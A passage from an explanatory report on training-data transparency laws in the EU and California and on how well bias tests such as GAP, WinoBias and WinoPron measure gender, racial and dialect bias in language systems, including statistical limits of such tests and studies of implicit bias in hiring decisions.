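OpenAI published the composition of GPT-3's training data but not of GPT-4's, as Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* points out. Laws in the European Union and California now require developers to disclose at least some of this information.

#### The European Union

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. In July 2025, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, published a form for this summary in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (European Commission, 2025). Companies use the form to report which websites they crawled and which crawlers they used, among other things. According to Slaughter and May's *Just in time*, they can give less detail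 about licensed data, and must publish the summary by the time they put the model on the EU market.

This duty took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it for another year. The Commission can now investigate, order corrections and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

Compliance rose as enforcement approached. In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reviewed five summaries and found none from the leading developers (*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, 2026). By early August, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin had found 39 (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). By early December, the lab had counted 80 in its online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, but could not find summaries for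 another 46 models that it believes need one.

The lab has graded 64 of the summaries, from A+ to F, using a method set out in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). These are some of the grades:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias 1.0 | Pleias | A | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
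| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

The graders favour disclosure, so a company might dispute their marks, but they also point to specific omissions. In August, none of the developers had listed the websites they crawled. Most named Common Crawl without giving the version. Common Crawl changes over time, so a reader cannot tell which pages a model learned from.

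According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August. AIAL reports that, as of early December, the office was investigating whether providers were complying with the duty to publish summaries.

#### California

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve categories, including where the data came from, how the developer cleaned it, and whether it contains personal information, copyrighted work or text produced by AI.

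*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces how legislators weakened the bill. After objections about trade secrets and vague definitions, they replaced "a description" with "a high-level summary" and accepted rough ranges instead of exact amounts of data. They also did not assign a particular agency to enforce it. The state's attorney general can probably sue under a general unfair competition law, but the penalty is at most $2,500 per violation, whereas fines under the AI Act can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

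OpenAI responded with a short list of broad categories, such as publicly available data and data from partners. Google posted one statement for all its generative AI services and acknowledged that the data may include copyrighted material and personal information. Shen and colleagues found Anthropic's document the most detailed, but concluded that none of the three was specific enough to protect people's privacy or copyright.

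#### Do these laws reach OntoNotes?

Neither law is likely to cover the Grenander system or a spaCy name recogniser, which are neither general-purpose nor generative. The AI Act also requires data for high-risk systems, such as some in health care, to be "sufficiently representative" of the people concerned, and this rule might apply to a product built on either of them. But the EU has postponed the rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

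### Would fuller disclosure help?

Blankvoort and colleagues argue that disclosure lets copyright holders check whether developers respected their wishes, privacy regulators look for sensitive data, and researchers study what goes into models. xAI, the developer of Grok, sued to block the California law, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets and publish statements against their will, and that the summaries would help competitors more than consumers. A federal court rejected the challenge in March 2026, and xAI was appealing in late October, according to Orr's *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (2026).

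The trade-secret objection has some merit against very detailed disclosure, because finding a good mixture of training data takes many expensive experiments, but it is weak against the vague summaries that companies have published so far. Blankvoort and colleagues reply that small open-source teams have managed to write good summaries. This shows the work is feasible, but these teams have less to lose from sharing their methods. Companies also have a legal motive for secrecy. Shen and colleagues point out that full disclosure could help people sue a developer over copyright or privacy, which may cost the developer far more than breaking the disclosure law.

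Orr supports transparency but thinks these laws require the wrong information. A list of contents gives little insight into why developers included a source or how anyone could contest that choice. For example, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic run their own web crawlers, and outsiders do not know how these select pages. Orr cites research showing that such selection can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. He also argues that developers document their work afterwards as a neat sequence of steps, which hides how improvised it was. This argument builds on interviews with dataset creators in Orr and Crawford's *The social construction of datasets* (2024).

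OntoNotes illustrates Orr's argument. Its compilers used the *Wall Street Journal* because the Penn Treebank had, and they chose broadcast news documents that another programme had already labelled. The contents alone could suggest that they considered the *Journal* a good sample of English, but convenience shaped the corpus at least as much as any idea of what English should include. The release document records both reasons, though, and the first question in a data statement is why the texts were chosen. Orr's criticism therefore applies more to the laws than to good documentation in general.

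Recording the reasons behind a dataset's make-up would not satisfy everyone either. An author who wants to know whether a model learned from her novel needs a way to search the training data, and Shen and colleagues note that no current policy requires one. An auditor who wants to judge whether the data represent a population needs a large random sample or the whole dataset. Although its documentation is incomplete, OntoNotes meets both needs for anyone with a licence, so it is easier to inspect than the training data of most leading models.

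Even complete access to the data would not reveal how a model behaves. Shen and colleagues point out that representative data is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, because developers can, for instance, give some examples more weight during training. ClinicalBERT's associations often contradicted those in the hospital notes it was trained on. The small and large spaCy models that Mishra and colleagues tested would have the same data statement for OntoNotes, although the small one missed far more names.

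## What does a bias test before deployment measure, and how precisely?

Grenander and colleagues suggest checking their system with specialised datasets such as GAP, a set of Wikipedia passages that Webster and colleagues released in 2018. They say only that this "may indicate" whether predictions are unfair by gender, and they report no GAP scores for their own system.

### How GAP works

Each GAP passage contains a pronoun and two marked names. In "Kathleen first appears when Theresa and Myra visit her in a prison", the marked names are Kathleen and Theresa, and "her" means Kathleen.

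Webster and colleagues had a program search Wikipedia for pronouns close to two names of the same gender. About nine in ten of the pronouns it found were masculine, so the team sampled the feminine ones more heavily to get equal numbers. They also made sure that the pronoun referred to the first name about as often as to the second, so that a system couldn't do well by always choosing the first.

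Three raters judged each of 8,604 passages. All three agreed on 73% of the passages, and all three gave different answers on 2%. In many passages with feminine pronouns, both names belonged to the same woman, for example a stage name and a married name. The team removed these passages, then removed masculine ones until the numbers matched again. The test set contains 2,000 of the 4,454 remaining passages, split equally between masculine and feminine pronouns.

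A system gets only the text and has to find the names itself. Webster and colleagues calculate its F1 separately for each gender and divide one by the other:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{F_1(\text{feminine})}{F_1(\text{masculine})}$$

A ratio of 1 means equal scores on masculine and feminine pronouns, and a lower ratio means the system did worse on feminine ones. On the test set, the neural system from the University of Washington scored 67.7 on masculine pronouns and 60.0 on feminine ones, a ratio of 0.89. A simple rule did better on both, scoring 69.4 and 64.4, a ratio of 0.93. The rule matches a pronoun that is the subject of its clause to the nearest name that is also a subject, does the same for objects, and otherwise picks the grammatically closest name.

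GAP covers only "he" and "she", so it does not test how a system treats people who use other pronouns. Webster and colleagues left other kinds of bias out of scope, and the scores are not split by race, religion, age or disability. The candidates all have names, so GAP does not test whether a system can link "her" to "the mechanic". None of the Grenander system's genre labels fits GAP's encyclopedia text, and a good score under the newswire label would reveal little about how the system handles text labelled as Bible or telephone conversation.

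#### A random guesser fails the test

GAP has equal numbers of men and women, but the two halves are not equally hard. Kocijan, Camburu and Lukasiewicz (2020), in *The Gap on GAP*, marked every personal name in the test set and found an average of 5.55 names in masculine passages and 6.30 in feminine ones. When the names in a passage are ranked by distance from the pronoun, with the closest ranked first, the correct name has an average rank of 1.86 in masculine passages and 2.32 in feminine ones.

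They then scored programs that ignore gender, using accuracy instead of F1. Picking a name at random gave a ratio of 0.85. Always picking the closest name gave 0.78, which looks like severe bias against women, and always picking the third closest gave 1.35, which looks like bias against men.

To correct for this, Kocijan and colleagues gave each passage a weight *w*. For every set *S* of passages with the same number of names, or with the right name in the same position, the weights satisfy

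$$\sum_{\text{masculine in } S} w = \sum_{\text{feminine in } S} w$$

With these weights, the random guesser scores 1.00. The team re-scored 16 real systems the same way, and most of the ratios hardly changed. SpanBERT-large, the most accurate of them, went from 0.94 to 0.93. So the uneven passages explain little of its gap, though they could easily mislead someone testing a weak system.

### Other ways to build a test

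The sentence pairs in WinoBias and Winogender avoid the problem of unequal passages, but their text is artificial. According to *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, templates allow precise control but lack the variety of natural language, while natural text may carry biases that are hard to tell apart from the model's. Most of the datasets in that survey are only in English.

In *Counter-GAP*, Xie, Kocijan and colleagues (2023) combined the two approaches by applying counterfactual substitution to passages from 1,575 books. They mainly used fiction because changing the gender of a historical figure can make a passage false. In one passage, Tom and Herbert compete for Julia's attention while Maria looks on. The second version swaps Tom with Herbert and Julia with Maria, leaving the genders unchanged. Two more versions swap the men with the women and change the pronouns to match. After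 annotators checked the results, 1,002 sets of four passages remained.

The team counted how often a system went from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, between versions. Their measure is

$$\Delta I = I_{\text{across genders}} - I_{\text{within genders}}$$

The second term is needed because replacing Tom with Maria changes the name as well as the gender, and some systems change their answer when any name changes.

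This measure can find a problem that GAP's ratio would miss. Suppose a system fails on the women's version of one passage and on the men's version of another. Its accuracy is the same for both genders, although gender changed the outcome both times. Xie and colleagues tested four systems fine-tuned on OntoNotes. One, BERT-large, was only 0.5 points more accurate on masculine passages, which could be chance, but its results changed significantly more often across genders than within them. The other three were between 1.9 and 3.6 points more accurate on masculine passages. The accuracy gap matters more if the concern is that women as a group get worse results, and inconsistency matters more if the concern is that a particular person's result can depend on gender.

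The simplest test reports errors on an ordinary test set separately for each group. This uses the system's real task and needs no new sentences, but it requires knowing which group each case belongs to. Ethayarajh points out in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* (2020) that most language datasets do not record this. Some groups may also have too few cases. Zhao and colleagues decided against selecting OntoNotes documents with more women because so few would have remained.

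Tests for other groups exist, but many do not suit a coreference resolver. BBQ, for example, covers nine demographic categories but requires a model to answer questions, which a resolver cannot do.

### How many cases does a test need?

Suppose a system gets 90% of GAP's 1,000 masculine passages right and 88% of its 1,000 feminine ones. A different sample of passages would have given slightly different figures. The usual 95% margin of error on the difference is

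$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.90\times 0.10}{1000}+\frac{0.88\times 0.12}{1000}} \approx 0.027$$

or 2.7 percentage points. The measured gap is 2 points, so the true gap could be nearly 5 points in favour of men or slightly in favour of women. The tester cannot rule out chance.

To have an 80% probability of detecting a true gap of this size, the tester would need

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.90\times 0.10+0.88\times 0.12)}{0.02^2} \approx 3{,}800$$

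passages for each gender, nearly four times as many as GAP's test set has. The 1.96 keeps false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 corresponds to the 80% probability. The gap is squared in the denominator, so detecting a gap of 1 point would take roughly four times as many passages again.

Sentence pairs need fewer cases. Imagine 1,000 pairs in which a system is right only with "he" in 30, right only with "she" in 10, and equally right or wrong with both in the other 960. The gap is again 2 points, but the margin is now

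$$\frac{1.96}{1000}\sqrt{30+10-\frac{(30-10)^2}{1000}} \approx 0.012$$

or 1.2 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The margin is smaller because a hard sentence is hard in both versions and drops out of the comparison.

Ethayarajh is much more pessimistic about WinoBias. He calculates that its 3,160 sentences can establish a gap only if it is at least 9.75 points, and that a gap of 5 points would need 11,903 sentences. His bound holds for any distribution of errors and assumes the largest possible variance. The ordinary formula, at its own worst case of 50% accuracy, gives a margin of about 3.5 points for 3,160 sentences. That margin is probably too small, because the formula treats the sentences as independent when they share 40 occupations and two basic patterns. The smallest gap that WinoBias can reliably establish is therefore uncertain, but Ethayarajh's 9.75 points is a cautious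 upper limit.

Testing more groups also raises the risk of false alarms. With eight groups, as in the study of names by Mishra and colleagues, there are 28 pairwise comparisons. If there were no real differences, a tester who accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm in each comparison would still expect one or two "significant" gaps. Stricter thresholds reduce this risk, but they require more cases to detect a real gap.

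### Why a pass proves less than a failure

According to a footnote in the WinoBias paper by Zhao and colleagues, the test sentences can show that a system has gender bias, but a system that passes may still have it. Rudinger and colleagues similarly write that Winogender may demonstrate bias in a system "but not prove its absence".

One reason is the number of cases. Suppose someone gives a name recogniser 300 women's names and it labels none of them as a place. If the true error rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no errors is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

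$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

so a true rate of about 1% is still compatible with a perfect result. In a million names, that would be 10,000 errors. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the tester would need about 3,000 names without an error. Even then, the limit applies only to names like those in the sample. Three hundred common English names would not support any conclusion about Yoruba ones.

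In principle, a system passes WinoBias if it is equally accurate on both kinds of sentence, but in practice Zhao and colleagues checked whether the difference was statistically significant. After all their changes, the feature-based system had a gap of 1.9 points on the harder sentences in the development half, which was significant, and 1.7 points in the test half, which was not. They concluded that it passed. This rule makes a smaller test easier to pass, because a difference of the same size is less likely to be significant with fewer sentences.

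A system can also pass because it does not understand the sentences, which probably explains Llama 2 Alpaca's small gap on WinoBias. *WinoPron* (Gautam, Steuer and colleagues, 2024) therefore looked only at pairs of sentences that a system had resolved correctly with at least one pronoun. It counted a failure on the same pair with another pronoun as bias, since the system had already shown that it could do the task.

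Failures are not always conclusive either. GAP's random guesser fails without being biased. A failure on matched pairs is stronger evidence, because only the pronoun has changed, but its cause may still be unclear. *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (Selvam, Dev and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a system that tends to link "she" to whichever person is nearest. On Winogender, this would count as a stereotype about occupations. The system is biased in the sense that it treats "he" and "she" differently, but retraining it on text about female engineers might not help.

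### Flaws in the test sentences

Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (*Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, 2021) inspected four popular bias tests by hand. They read all 120 pairs in Winogender and 100 randomly chosen pairs from each of the other datasets, looking for anything that made it unclear what a pair measured.

| Test | Pairs with no flaw found | Pairs with at most basic slips |
|---|---|---|
| Winogender | 58% | 59% |
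| WinoBias, grammar is enough | 38% | 48% |
| WinoBias, needs world knowledge | 22% | 28% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3% | 7% |
| StereoSet, within a sentence | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, between sentences | 0% | 9% |

Some test sentences contain basic slips, such as typing errors and missing words. In one WinoBias sentence, a cleaner "wrote to the manager and ask him for advice". Other flaws are more serious. In another WinoBias sentence, a supervisor berates an accountant for "his poor behavior", and the answer key attributes the behaviour to the supervisor. In a third, a labourer persuades a clerk to give up because "he" or "she" was stronger. A system that fails on the "she" version might be relying on a stereotype about strength rather than one about labourers.

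These percentages do not translate directly into wrong scores. A typing error in both versions of a pair affects both, and a wrong answer key will usually add noise without favouring either gender. An extra stereotype is worse because it can push the score in one direction. The CrowS-Pairs result also weakens some of the evidence given earlier. Biderman and colleagues used that test and WinoBias to show that swapping pronouns in the training text reduced bias, and their WinoBias results now look like the stronger evidence.

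#### Small changes in wording

Selvam and colleagues tested how much a score depends on wording that should not matter. They rewrote Winogender sentences by replacing a word with a synonym ("future payments" became "upcoming payments") or by adding an adjective or a short clause. Then they counted how often each system gave different answers for the "he" and "she" versions of a sentence.

The scores changed enough to alter the ranking of systems. On the original sentences, a SpanBERT system looked less biased than the small version of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, but it looked more biased when an adjective was added before the occupation or a clause after the other person. BiasNLI, a test of whether models draw stereotyped conclusions from a sentence, had the same problem. Negating its verbs, for example by changing "bought" to "did not buy", cut one model's measured bias from 41.64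 to 13.40.

Some of these changes alter the meaning more than others. A reader might reasonably treat a "cruel engineer" differently from an engineer, whereas a synonym should make no difference. Winogender also has only 120 templates. If a system changes its answer on 10% of them, the margin of error is about 5 points, so we should expect some closely matched systems to change places in the ranking. Selvam and colleagues recommend reporting the uncertainty along with the score, which would at least stop a buyer from choosing between two systems on a difference of 2 points.

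#### The repaired Winogender sentences

Gautam and colleagues found faults in Winogender and rewrote it as WinoPron. In some pairs, the two sentences differed before the pronoun, although only the ending should reveal the answer, and 17% of the templates needed changes to work with singular "they". Winogender also had 89 templates for "he" or "she" and 27 for "his" or "her" as a possessive, but only 4 for "him" or "her" as an object. WinoPron has 120 templates for each form and adds the newer pronoun "xe", for a total of 1,440 sentences.

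All nine models tested scored lower on the new sentences, by 10 F1 points on average. The new set corrects mistakes but also contains more of what models find hard, so the drop can't be attributed to the corrections alone. Two specialised coreference systems did far worse than chance on "xe", and every model had more trouble with "him" than with "he".

The forms of a pronoun also differ in bias. SpanBERT-base tended to link "them" to a manager incorrectly and to miss correct links between "their" and a manager. For both sizes of SpanBERT, "she" and the object form "her" caused biased errors on entirely different occupations. A system could therefore do well on Winogender, which has only 4 object templates, and still be biased when a woman is the object of a sentence.

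The two sizes of SpanBERT were trained on the same data, yet the occupations on which they were biased hardly overlapped. Their lists for "he" and "she" scored between 0.10 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Testing one version of a system is therefore a poor substitute for testing the version that people will use.

### Names and pronouns as stand-ins for people

Bias tests rarely contain information about real people's gender, race or religion, and use pronouns and names instead. In GAP, a person's gender is whatever the pronoun implies. Kocijan and colleagues note that this will be wrong if the writer has misgendered someone, though they found few such cases. Xie and colleagues used a program that guesses gender from first names, based on usage in English-speaking countries.

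For pronouns, Gautam and colleagues recommend describing the result as a difference between "he" and "she", and justifying any further conclusion about men and women. In a coreference test, that conclusion is often easy to justify because English text refers to most women as "she". It is harder to justify for people whose pronouns vary or who use "they".

Names are a weaker stand-in for social groups, especially for race. Blodgett and colleagues criticise a CrowS-Pairs item that uses "Julius" and "Tom" to represent two racial groups, because nobody had tested whether the names represent those groups reliably. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) surveys the problems with linking names to social groups, including systematic error and cultural insensitivity.

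If a name recogniser misses "Alya", everyone called Alya is affected, whatever group they belong to. To conclude that it works worse for Muslim women, we also need to know how many Muslim women have names like those in the test. Researchers usually pick names that are typical of one group, but many members of that group will have names that are common everywhere. The test can therefore exaggerate the average difference between groups even when it correctly measures the difference for people with the typical names.

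### When the system has already seen the test

Gautam and colleagues tried to keep WinoPron out of training data, which may already contain WinoBias and Winogender. They did not publish the dataset as plain text, and they avoided testing commercial models whose owners might keep the sentences. They still advise caution about results from any model trained on data from after August 2024.

GAP has a version of this problem that its makers could not have avoided, because its passages come from Wikipedia. XLNet's pretraining text included Wikipedia, so the encoder in the Grenander system may well have been trained on some of the same articles. That text would not have included the annotators' answers, but training on an article about Kathleen makes it easier to predict who "her" refers to in a passage from it.

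Developers can also train on GAP deliberately, since it includes passages meant for development. One BERT system that Kocijan and colleagues re-scored had a weighted ratio of 0.87 before such training and 0.97 afterwards, a statistically significant change. The training may have reduced the system's bias in general, or may only have taught it to handle passages like those in GAP. A tester would need a different kind of passage, such as those in Counter-GAP, to find out which.

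### Do coreference tests agree with each other?

Recent work has raised doubts about coreference tests in general, not just tests for bias. *Challenges to Evaluating the Generalization of Coreference Resolution Models* (Porada, Olteanu and colleagues, 2023) compares seven English datasets and finds that they define coreference differently. In a passage about melting permafrost, for example, annotators of the PreCo dataset linked the word "trees" to a later mention of "trees". OntoNotes annotators would usually leave two such general mentions unlinked. A system that learned to do the same from OntoNotes is marked wrong when it is tested on PreCo.

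If a system makes more errors on one community's text than on another's, and different teams annotated the two, part of the gap may come from differences in annotation. GAP and WinoBias are less exposed to this problem because annotators would link a personal pronoun to the person it refers to under almost any definition of coreference.

Porada (2025) adds in a doctoral thesis, *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, that different benchmarks rank the same models differently. Current language models beat older systems on standard tests in some types of text, but often fail after small changes to the context that would not trouble a person. The 2026 study of Winogender described earlier, in which one additional sentence shifted every model's choice of pronoun, fits this pattern. A bias score therefore applies to the sentences in the test and, with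 less certainty, to others like them.

### The case for using the tests anyway

None of these critics proposes giving up on testing. Blodgett and colleagues worry that their paper could discourage people from using existing tests, and Selvam and colleagues accept that such tests help expose errors that follow stereotypes. Zhao and colleagues claimed only that their sentence templates reveal bias in practice, not that the templates were complete.

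The Washington system's original gap of 27.2 points on the harder WinoBias test sentences supports them. That gap is nearly three times the limit Ethayarajh calculated for the full set, and although the harder sentences are only part of that set, chance is very unlikely to have produced a gap this large.

Badly written sentences also cannot have caused most of the original gap, because retraining cut it to 2.1 points on the same sentences, with the same typing errors and wrong answer keys. The remaining gap is small enough that it could come from real bias, flawed sentences or chance, and a tester cannot determine which from WinoBias.

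## Does a passed test predict how people are treated in use?

A good WinoBias score means a system linked pronouns to job titles about equally well for men and women in some short sentences. Employers and hospitals need to know how the system affects the people whose documents it processes, and pronoun links are only a small part of that.

Talat and Blodgett (2025) describe four kinds of harm in *Ethics and Bias in Natural Language Processing*. An *allocative harm* is the loss of an opportunity or resource, such as a job interview. A *representational harm* occurs when a system stereotypes, demeans or erases a group. A *quality-of-service harm* occurs when a system works worse for some people, who may then need extra effort to get the same result. The fourth is the effect on how people feel. In one study they cite, Black participants felt more self-conscious than white participants when using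 voice assistants that misheard Black users more often.

### From a wrong label to a lost interview

*Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a *hazard*, a possible source of harm, from the harm itself. The *risk* combines how likely the harm is with how serious it would be. An error by a name recogniser is a hazard, and the risk it poses depends on the rest of the product.

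Suppose a recruitment company builds profiles from CVs and reference letters, using a name recogniser and a coreference resolver trained on OntoNotes. One letter reads "Charlotte ran the depot. She cut delays by a third." For Charlotte to lose an interview, all of this has to happen:

1. The recogniser labels "Charlotte" as a city, as Flair did in the tests by Mehrabi and colleagues.
2. The resolver links "She" to "Charlotte", but the profile builder keeps only facts about people, so it drops the achievement.
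3. The ranking program would have given her credit for it, so her score falls.
4. The lower score puts her below the cut-off.
5. No recruiter reads the letter.

Suppose the first two steps affect 5% of women's letters and 2% of men's. If one in five of these errors lowers a score, and one in ten of the lowered scores falls below the cut-off, then 10 in 10,000 women and 4 in 10,000 men lose an interview. A recruiter who read every letter could prevent most of these losses. But if fifty employers buy the same product, Charlotte may lose an interview at all fifty for the same reason. The ranking program may also have its own bias, which a test of the name recogniser would not detect.

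A coreference error could do similar damage by crediting Charlotte's work to a male colleague. Representational harm requires fewer steps, since she only has to receive an automatic email that calls her "he".

### Do biased word vectors make biased systems?

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether bias inside a system predicts bias in what it does. They used a common measure called WEAT, which compares how close words lie to male and female words. For a word *w*, it calculates

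$$s(w)=\text{average}\cos(w,\text{male words})-\text{average}\cos(w,\text{female words})$$

where the cosine is higher for words with more similar vectors. WEAT then compares these values for two topics, such as career and family.

Researchers made word vectors more or less biased by removing some sentences from the training text or by adjusting the finished vectors. They put the vectors into the University of Washington's coreference system, trained it on OntoNotes and measured its gap on WinoBias. They also built systems to detect hate speech in English and Spanish. The WEAT score had a moderate positive correlation with the coreference gap for word2vec vectors, but no significant correlation for fastText vectors. For hate speech, most comparisons showed no relationship, and a few showed a negative one.

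Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, pointed out that the WEAT lists in this experiment covered topics such as maths and the arts, while WinoBias is about occupations. They repeated the coreference experiment with 45 sets of vectors and used WinoBias's own occupations in the WEAT calculation. The correlations were between 0.83 and 0.91, compared with −0.22 to 0.11 with the old lists. Matching the words made little difference for hate speech, where the correlations stayed between −0.23 and 0.33.

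So a measure inside a system can predict its behaviour when both concern the same words and the task depends directly on those words. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) likewise found that in language models, a strong correlation disappeared when the two measurements used different datasets. Even with matched words, a good score inside the system does not guarantee unbiased behaviour. Katô and Miyao found that vectors with a WEAT score of zero still gave a WinoBias gap of about 10 F1 points. Some of that gap could come from OntoNotes, since a gap also remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced only the vectors.

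### Do short tests predict longer tasks?

WinoBias is itself a test, so these correlations only connect one measurement with another. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) compared short tests with tasks that people give to chatbots, using three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Flan-PaLM.

One short test used the WinoBias sentences, and the others measured how likely a model was to produce particular gendered words after a phrase such as "accountant is". For the realistic tasks, the models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a certain job, descriptions of imaginary users of a product, and short texts for people learning English. The team covered 40 occupations and generated 30 or 64 texts for each one, depending on the model. They counted pronouns to decide whether each text was about a man or a woman.

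They scored both short and long tasks on how far the output followed stereotypes, how far it was from an even split, and how much it favoured men overall. For example, if 24 of 30 stories about a nurse had a female hero, the stereotype score for nurses would be 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

Among the Llama models, the middle size had the least bias on all three short tests. On realistic tasks, it had the least bias in only two of nine comparisons, fewer than the three expected from picking a model at random. The results for Flan-PaLM were similar. The realistic tasks also gave different results from each other, so a developer who checked bedtime stories would learn little about bias in language exercises.

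Seven models from two families are a small sample, and all the tests concerned gender and occupation. The results are still a good reason not to choose between similar models on a short test alone. They don't show that a very large gap on such a test is harmless.

Predicting someone's occupation from a short biography is a task closer to hiring. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) trained five language models to do this and compared their bias on this task with several standard measures of bias. Some measures tracked it well, but CrowS-Pairs, the test in which Blodgett and colleagues found many flawed items, tracked it less closely.

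### Passing direct questions and failing indirect ones

In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) started with GPT-4, which seemed to have little bias. On BBQ questions that lacked the information needed to answer, it declined to guess 98% of the time. It also showed little difference between groups on 70 yes-or-no decisions.

The team then adapted a psychological test of associations. They gave a model two names, such as Julia and Ben, and asked it to write one of them next to each word in a list that mixed words about weddings with words about offices. The score is the share of Julia's words that are about weddings plus the share of Ben's that are about offices, minus 1. An even split scores 0 and a completely stereotyped one scores 1. The average result across eight models, including GPT-4, was stereotyped for 19 of the 21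 associations tested, which covered race, gender, religion and health.

Bai and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to make decisions. It tended to suggest that Ben lead a management workshop and Julia a wedding workshop. It was also more likely to recommend a Black candidate for a secretarial job and a white candidate for an executive one. The odds of a stereotyped decision were about 2.7 times higher when the association score was 1 than when it was 0. But GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so some of this link could come from the model keeping its decisions consistent with its own word list.

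GPT-4 showed more bias when it had to divide two roles between two people than when it considered one person at a time. In the one-person case, it answered yes to a female student studying science 91% of the time. Employers also have to choose between people, so tests that cover one candidate at a time could miss bias.

#### Dialect

In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested 12 versions of five language models. They gave the models tweets in African American English or standard American English and asked what the writer was like, without mentioning race. One part of the study used 2,019 tweets with translations, so that both versions had the same meaning.

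When the prompt named African Americans directly, GPT-4's strongest associations included "passionate" and "intelligent". When the prompt contained African American English but didn't name the group, they included "suspicious" and "aggressive". The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they chose conviction in 68.7% of cases for African American English and 62.1% for standard English. For a murderer facing life in prison or death, they chose death in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

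These percentages show what the models do when they have no other information. They don't predict real verdicts, since no court should decide a case this way. The published version of the study, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), also reports experiments with Appalachian English and with noisy text. Hofmann and colleagues concluded that a general bias against dialects or non-standard writing could not adequately explain the results.

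Training on human feedback seems to have improved only the direct answers. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of words the models linked to African Americans rose from −0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5, which had this training. Words linked to the dialect scored −1.15 for GPT-3 and −1.03 for GPT-3.5, a difference that could be due to chance. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) reports a similar pattern for other stereotypes, and found that open bias fell but indirect bias grew with larger models and more training data.

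Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers filter out and train away open racism but miss prejudice against a dialect because they don't recognise it. The models have also had little ordinary writing in African American English to learn from. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites estimates that it makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training sets.

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) reports the same split in 19 newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. When texts about a person differed only in the person's name, the models called people with distinctively Black names hireable 3.1 percentage points more often than people with white names. When the same introduction was written in African American English instead of standard English, they called the writer hireable 30.5 percentage points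 less often. All 19 models showed both differences.

Törnberg's explanation is that developers correct the bias that auditors look for, and that names are the easiest thing to audit. If so, a company that tested its system only by swapping names on CVs would conclude that the system was fair, or even generous to minorities. The dialect effect may be smaller in real applications, though. Törnberg created the dialect texts by adding features from a list, and many applicants would use fewer of them in a cover letter. Hofmann and colleagues found weaker stereotypes when a text had fewer dialect features.

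#### When an association does not affect the decision

Other evidence suggests that not every association affects decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight recent models on Chilean surnames that suggest high social status. When forced to guess, seven of the eight linked these surnames to prestigious universities and schools significantly more often than they did common surnames. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the difference was 62 percentage points.

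The models then scored imaginary candidates for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid. Changing the surname hardly affected the scores. For five models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, the results ruled out a difference of more than 0.10 standard deviations. Results for the other three were less certain. Across the eight models, the correlation between the models' associations and their decisions was only 0.20, but with so few models, the true correlation could be much higher or lower.

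The amount of evidence about each person may explain much of the difference from Bai and colleagues' results. The Chilean candidates came with four kinds of relevant evidence, while Julia and Ben had little to distinguish them except their names. A detailed CV may therefore protect an applicant better than a short one.

### Why do hiring audits disagree?

Most audits of hiring models use a method from economics in which researchers submit applications that are identical except for the name and compare the results. Their findings conflict, even about which group the models favour.

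*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) summarises two studies of CV screening with different results. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested systems that match CVs to jobs by comparing vectors, and found that they favoured white names in 85% of comparisons. An and colleagues (2025) had chatbots score over 360,000 randomised CVs. The chatbots gave lower scores to Black men and higher scores to Black women, so an audit that combined men and women could have missed both effects.

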